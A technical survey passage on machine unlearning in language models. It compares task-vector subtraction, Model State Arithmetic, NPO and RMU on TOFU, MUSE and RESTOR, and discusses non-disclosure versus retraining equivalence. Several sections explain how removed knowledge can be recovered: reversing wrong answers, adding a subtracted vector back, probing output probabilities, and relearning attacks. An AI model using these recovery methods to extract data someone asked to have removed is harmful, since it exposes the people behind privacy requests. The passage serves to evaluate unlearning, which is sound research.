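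Filtering the requests before fine-tuning could reduce the overlap. Xu and colleagues compare each passage of a new request with earlier ones and drop new passages that are nearly the same. Passages with similar wording can contain different information, as in "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", so they keep a similar passage if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. In their method, which trains the model to forget, turning off the filter lowered the utility score after 300 requests from 0.71 to 0.63. A developer could use the same filter with task vectors but would need some record of the earlier requests.

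Keeping the original model is a problem for privacy requests because it still contains everything people have asked the developer to remove. Deleting it and storing only the vectors wouldn't solve this, since anyone with the edited model could add a vector back. A developer who subtracts from the latest model each time can delete the previous version and the vector after the edit.

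## Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information behind it. Whether a removal has succeeded therefore depends on the standard:

- Non-disclosure means that the model no longer gives the answer.
- Retraining equivalence means that nobody can tell the model apart from one retrained without the forget set.
- Resistance to recovery means that nobody can cheaply restore the knowledge.

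Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that only retraining equivalence should be called "machine unlearning". Suppose a developer trained a model on someone else's worked mathematics problems without permission and now has to remove them. If the model refuses those problems, it meets the non-disclosure standard. But their influence remains if they also taught the model to reason better and it still solves similar problems that a model retrained without them couldn't.

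One common definition of equivalence between an edited model and a retrained one uses two small numbers, ε and δ. The probability of every possible outcome under either model must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the probabilities can differ by about 10 percent. Suppose a retrained model is asked about a novelist who was not in its training data and answers "Paris" 20 percent of the time, while the edited model nearly always refuses and answers "Paris" 0.1 percent of the time. The ratio is 200, so with δ = 0, ε would have to be at least 5.3. Refusing withholds the information but leaves the edited model far from equivalent to the retrained one.

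Most early work on subtraction tested only non-disclosure. Ilharco and colleagues, for instance, judged forgetting by how far accuracy on the target fell. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting the Past* that such tests can miss traces of the target that remain in the model. They trained OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on MUSE's books and then used plain subtraction to remove four of them. The overlap between the model's continuations and the forgotten text fell from 0.49 to 0.13, slightly below the retrained model's 0.17. Yet a membership inference test could still tell a forgotten passage from an unseen one in 92 percent of pairs, compared with 45 percent for the retrained model.

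### Wrong answers that give away the right ones

Suppose a model gets 95 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. Anyone who reverses its replies will be right 95 percent of the time. If yes and no are equally common and the model errs equally often on both, each reply carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the answer, where p is the model's accuracy. One bit would settle the question. The formula gives 0.71 bits at 95 percent accuracy, 0.71 bits at 5 percent and none at 50 percent. A developer who wants the answers gone should therefore aim for the accuracy of guessing, or whatever a retrained model would achieve. Li and colleagues' coloured digits illustrate the problem, since the edited model scored about 5 percent on the contradictory task and reversing its replies would have classified nearly every digit correctly.

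An outsider has to know that the replies are reversed, but can usually find out by asking a few questions with known answers. A model that was guessing would get five two-choice questions in a row wrong only 1 time in 32.

Reversal reveals less when there are more options. If a model always answers four-option questions wrongly, each answer rules out one option and raises the chance of a correct guess from 25 to 33 percent. Ruling out one phone number barely improves the chance of guessing the right one. The model's probabilities can reveal much more than its replies, though. If a retrained model would give a thousand candidate numbers about equal probability, and the edited model gives one of them a probability a thousand times lower than the rest, that is probably the number someone wanted removed.

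A model retrained without the forget set would make something up if asked about one of TOFU's invented authors, as it would for any unfamiliar name. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to discuss certain authors may also reveal that they were in the forget set.

### Putting the vector back

Subtracting a task vector is reversible. If the edited weights are θ − λτ, adding λτ restores θ, apart from rounding. In the two-weight example, the edited weights were (0.8, 2.05), and adding back (0.2, −0.05) restores the original (1.0, 2.0). If a developer releases the edited model, anyone who also has the vector can recover the original, so by the standard of resistance to recovery, the knowledge has not been removed for them.

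Anyone who knows how a model's weights were changed can reverse the change, even if it was made by gradient ascent. With subtraction, however, the developer must first create the change as a separate object, often a small adapter file that is easy to copy. The developer must then protect that object as carefully as the forget set.

Deleting the vector may not be enough if outsiders can make another one. They have everything they need if the text is a published novel and an earlier version of the model is public. Their vector may not have to match the original, since Park and Cho found that image classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds had rather different weight changes with nearly identical effects. This is less of a risk for privacy requests, because anyone who has the private text needed to rebuild the vector already knows the secret. If the developer released the original model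 before the request arrived, people who downloaded it can keep using it.

### Model State Arithmetic

Rezaei and colleagues' main proposal is aimed at retraining equivalence. Plain subtraction, as they use the term, fine-tunes the finished model, which has already learned the forget set, so the vector is a poor record of what that material taught it. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), computes the vector from a checkpoint that the developer saved before the model met the material:

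1. Take the checkpoint's weights, θ₀, and fine-tune them on the forget set to get θ₁. The forget vector is θ₁ − θ₀.
2. If retained data are available, fine-tune θ₀ separately on a sample of them, normally the same size as the forget set, to get θ₂. The retain vector is θ₂ − θ₀.
3. Combine both with the finished model's weights: θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀), where β is the strength of the retain vector.

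MSA is the same construction that Cai and colleagues used if it omits the retain vector and uses a checkpoint from immediately before the model trained on the forget set. MSA also allows much older checkpoints. The developer can't use the checkpoint itself as the final model, because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

To measure equivalence on TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o each answer from the edited model and asked whether it most resembled the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false answers. The table gives results for removing 20 authors from a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. RMU is the method that scrambles activations on unwanted text, and NPO is negative preference optimization. The last column is TOFU's p-value, where 1 is best.

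| Method | Avoids the true answer | Matches the retrained model's answer | Keeps facts about other authors | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 85% | 25% | 46% | 0.86 |
| RMU | 85% | 10% | 97% | 0.94 |
| NPO | 66% | 25% | 92% | 0.0003 |
| MSA | 81% | 44% | 85% | 0.28 |

The retrained model avoided the true answer 82 percent of the time. Plain subtraction came close to that rate but lost more than half of the facts about the other authors. MSA kept most of those facts and matched the retrained model's answers far more often than plain subtraction did.

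Forget quality ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order. It compares probabilities for a fixed set of true and false answers, so a model can score well while generating answers that a retrained model never would. RMU had the best forget quality and the worst match with the retrained model's answers. So a high forget-quality p-value on TOFU is, by itself, weak evidence that an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one.

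MSA's 44 percent is also hard to interpret. The retrained model scored 98 percent only because GPT-4o was comparing that model's answers with themselves. A second model retrained with another random seed would invent different details about an unknown author and would presumably score much lower. Rezaei and colleagues also chose every method's settings with a formula that rewards matching the retrained model, a model that a developer wouldn't have.

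They provide stronger evidence with RESTOR, a benchmark that first trains a model on false statements about well-known people and things. Successful removal should bring back the correct answers, so a model can't do well by refusing or producing nonsense. Training on the false statements lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) from 64.8 to 44.3 percent. MSA raised it to 64.0 percent, NPO to 48.5 and plain subtraction only to 44.5. MSA used no retained data in this test, so the gain came from the forget vector alone.

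On MUSE's books, MSA with the checkpoint from immediately before the books lowered OLMo-2's membership score to 37 percent, compared with 45 percent for the retrained model and 92 percent for plain subtraction. It also scored 0.65 on questions about the retained books, compared with 0.67 for the retrained model and 0.48 for plain subtraction. With an older checkpoint, from after 2.2 trillion of the model's roughly 4 trillion training tokens, the membership score was 4 percent. Rezaei and colleagues mark this in their table as at least as good as retraining because they count lower scores as better. But an outsider who reversed the test's answers would pick out the forgotten passage in 96 percent of pairs, more reliably than after plain subtraction. Their separate privacy leakage score does reflect this problem.

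### What MSA demands of the developer

The checkpoint has to predate the model's first exposure to the material. Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on TOFU, then on ordinary web text, then on TOFU again. Forget quality was 0.37 and 0.64 with the two checkpoints taken before any exposure to TOFU, and at most 0.00002 with the three taken later.

The developer therefore needs a record of when each document appeared in training, as well as the saved checkpoints. Many companies already save checkpoints in case training fails. A checkpoint from before the model was trained on the forget set raises no privacy problem for that request, unlike a saved copy of the finished model. Outsiders can use the method only on models with published checkpoints, such as the OLMo and Pythia families, or when the material was added in a late training stage and the model from before that stage is public.

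How close the checkpoint must be depends on the material. On RESTOR, a checkpoint from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier worked almost as well as the latest one. On TOFU, using the earlier checkpoint lowered the share of facts kept about other authors from 82 to 64 percent. This could be a serious limit for text that appears all over the web. A model may be trained on such text so early that the only clean checkpoints have learned very little. The experiments didn't test MSA in this case, because the forget set was always introduced after the main training had ended.

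Other methods don't benefit from old checkpoints in the same way. When Rezaei and colleagues ran NPO on an earlier model and applied the resulting weight change to the finished one, the finished model kept fewer facts about other authors than it did after ordinary NPO. That makes sense, because NPO has nothing to remove from a model that wasn't trained on the material, whereas MSA uses the checkpoint only to learn the material.

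### When the order of training matters

Methods that use only the forget set may be unable to achieve retraining equivalence. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) considers two models that trained on the same datasets in opposite orders and so ended with different weights. It proves for linear regression that, if both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, the squared difference between their predictions eventually grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive constant. After enough steps, at most one of the models can be close to a given retrained model.

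They found a similar divergence in language models. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on four datasets, one after another, and varied only the position of the dataset to be unlearned, which consisted of refusals to harmful requests. One pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 7.9, 5.3 and 6.3 when that dataset came first, second and third, but by only 0.2 when it came last. TOFU and MUSE normally put the data to be unlearned in the last stage of training, so their results may not apply to material a model learned earlier.

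The theorem doesn't cover subtraction, but the same linear model shows what would happen. Let Δ be the initial difference between the two models' weights, counting only directions that affect predictions on the forget set. Fine-tuning both models on that set until they fit it brings the difference to zero, so their task vectors differ by −Δ. After subtraction, the difference is

Δ − λ(−Δ) = (1 + λ)Δ.

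With λ = 1, the difference between the models doubles, which is far better than exponential growth but still moves them further apart. With MSA, both models could use the same vector from a shared checkpoint, and the difference would stay at Δ, so neither method would bring the models closer together. Arguably, they don't have to match, since retraining in each order would also produce two different models. By that standard, though, the developer needs to know the order of training to define success.

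### Forgotten and retained questions in one prompt

Even non-disclosure depends on how someone asks. Benchmarks usually put one question at a time, but a real user may ask several at once. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, combine a question about the forget set and one about the retain set in a single prompt, in both orders, and score how much of each true answer the model gives. The separability score (SEPS) is

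SEPS = max(average score on retained questions − average score on forgotten questions, 0).

If a model scores 0.6 on the retained questions and 0.2 on the forgotten ones, its SEPS is 0.4. A model that refuses everything or answers everything gets 0.

Subtraction was tested on the MUSE benchmark with Llama-2. The full model was trained further on the forget set, and the resulting task vector, scaled by λ = 5, was subtracted from it. Higher is better in every column.

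| Corpus | Utility, one question | Forgetting, one question | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.338 | 0.774 | 0.104 |
| News | 0.311 | 0.480 | 0 |

On books, subtraction had the highest SEPS of the seven methods tested, and the next best scored 0.048. On news, no method scored above 0.01. Tests with single questions suggested that subtraction had removed much of the books' content, but when prompts mixed questions about retained and forgotten material, the model gave only slightly more of the answers it was meant to keep than of those it was meant to forget.

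An unlearned model could match a retrained one without reaching a perfect score of 1. On single questions about the news articles, the MUSE benchmark's retrained model scored 0.33 on the forget set and 0.55 on the retain set, a gap of only 0.22. Jeung and colleagues include no retrained model in their MUSE results, so some of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of answering two questions at once.

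Their TOFU experiments, which didn't include subtraction, show that unlearned models can fail on mixed prompts in two ways. With methods that make a model's output unpredictable on the forget set, a forgotten question in the prompt also ruined the answer to the retained one. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to answer the first question and refuse the second, regardless of which was supposed to be forgotten. They also disclosed more in reply to a forgotten question when another forgotten question followed it, so the answer was still in the model. Training on mixed prompts raised the best SEPS for removing two authors from 0.28 to 0.55. That training teaches the model when to refuse, so it improves non-disclosure without showing that the knowledge is gone.

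### How easily the knowledge comes back

No published study appears to have measured how quickly a language model relearns material after a task vector is subtracted. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from Dou and colleagues, who found that scores on books they had already removed sometimes rose again while they were removing others, without any attempt to restore the earlier ones.

The results for other methods are discouraging. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, and reports that a little further training brought the model's score back to within 0.7 points of the original. Clever prompts, examples in the prompt and quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, did not restore the score. The model would therefore have passed a demanding test of non-disclosure even though further training could easily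 restore its performance. Yoon and colleagues cite other work in which rephrased questions or quantization alone revealed supposedly forgotten material, so a model's resistance to one kind of test is weak evidence that it will resist another.

Subtraction may be vulnerable too, because it moves the weights along a single direction, and training on part of the forget set would probably move them partway back. Facts left out of that training could then return as well. How many return would depend on how much the facts have in common, and it might be few for unrelated facts about invented authors.

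A fair measurement needs to separate recovery from ordinary learning, since even a model retrained without the material can learn it from further training. One solution is to train the edited model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures accuracy on such held-out questions and warns against comparing only the gains. If one model goes from 30 to 50 percent and another from 45 to 55, the second gains less but ends up more accurate. The study therefore compares methods at points where they have forgotten equally well. For subtraction, adjusting λ makes such a point easy to find. Giving the retrained model the same further training would show how much of the improvement was new learning.
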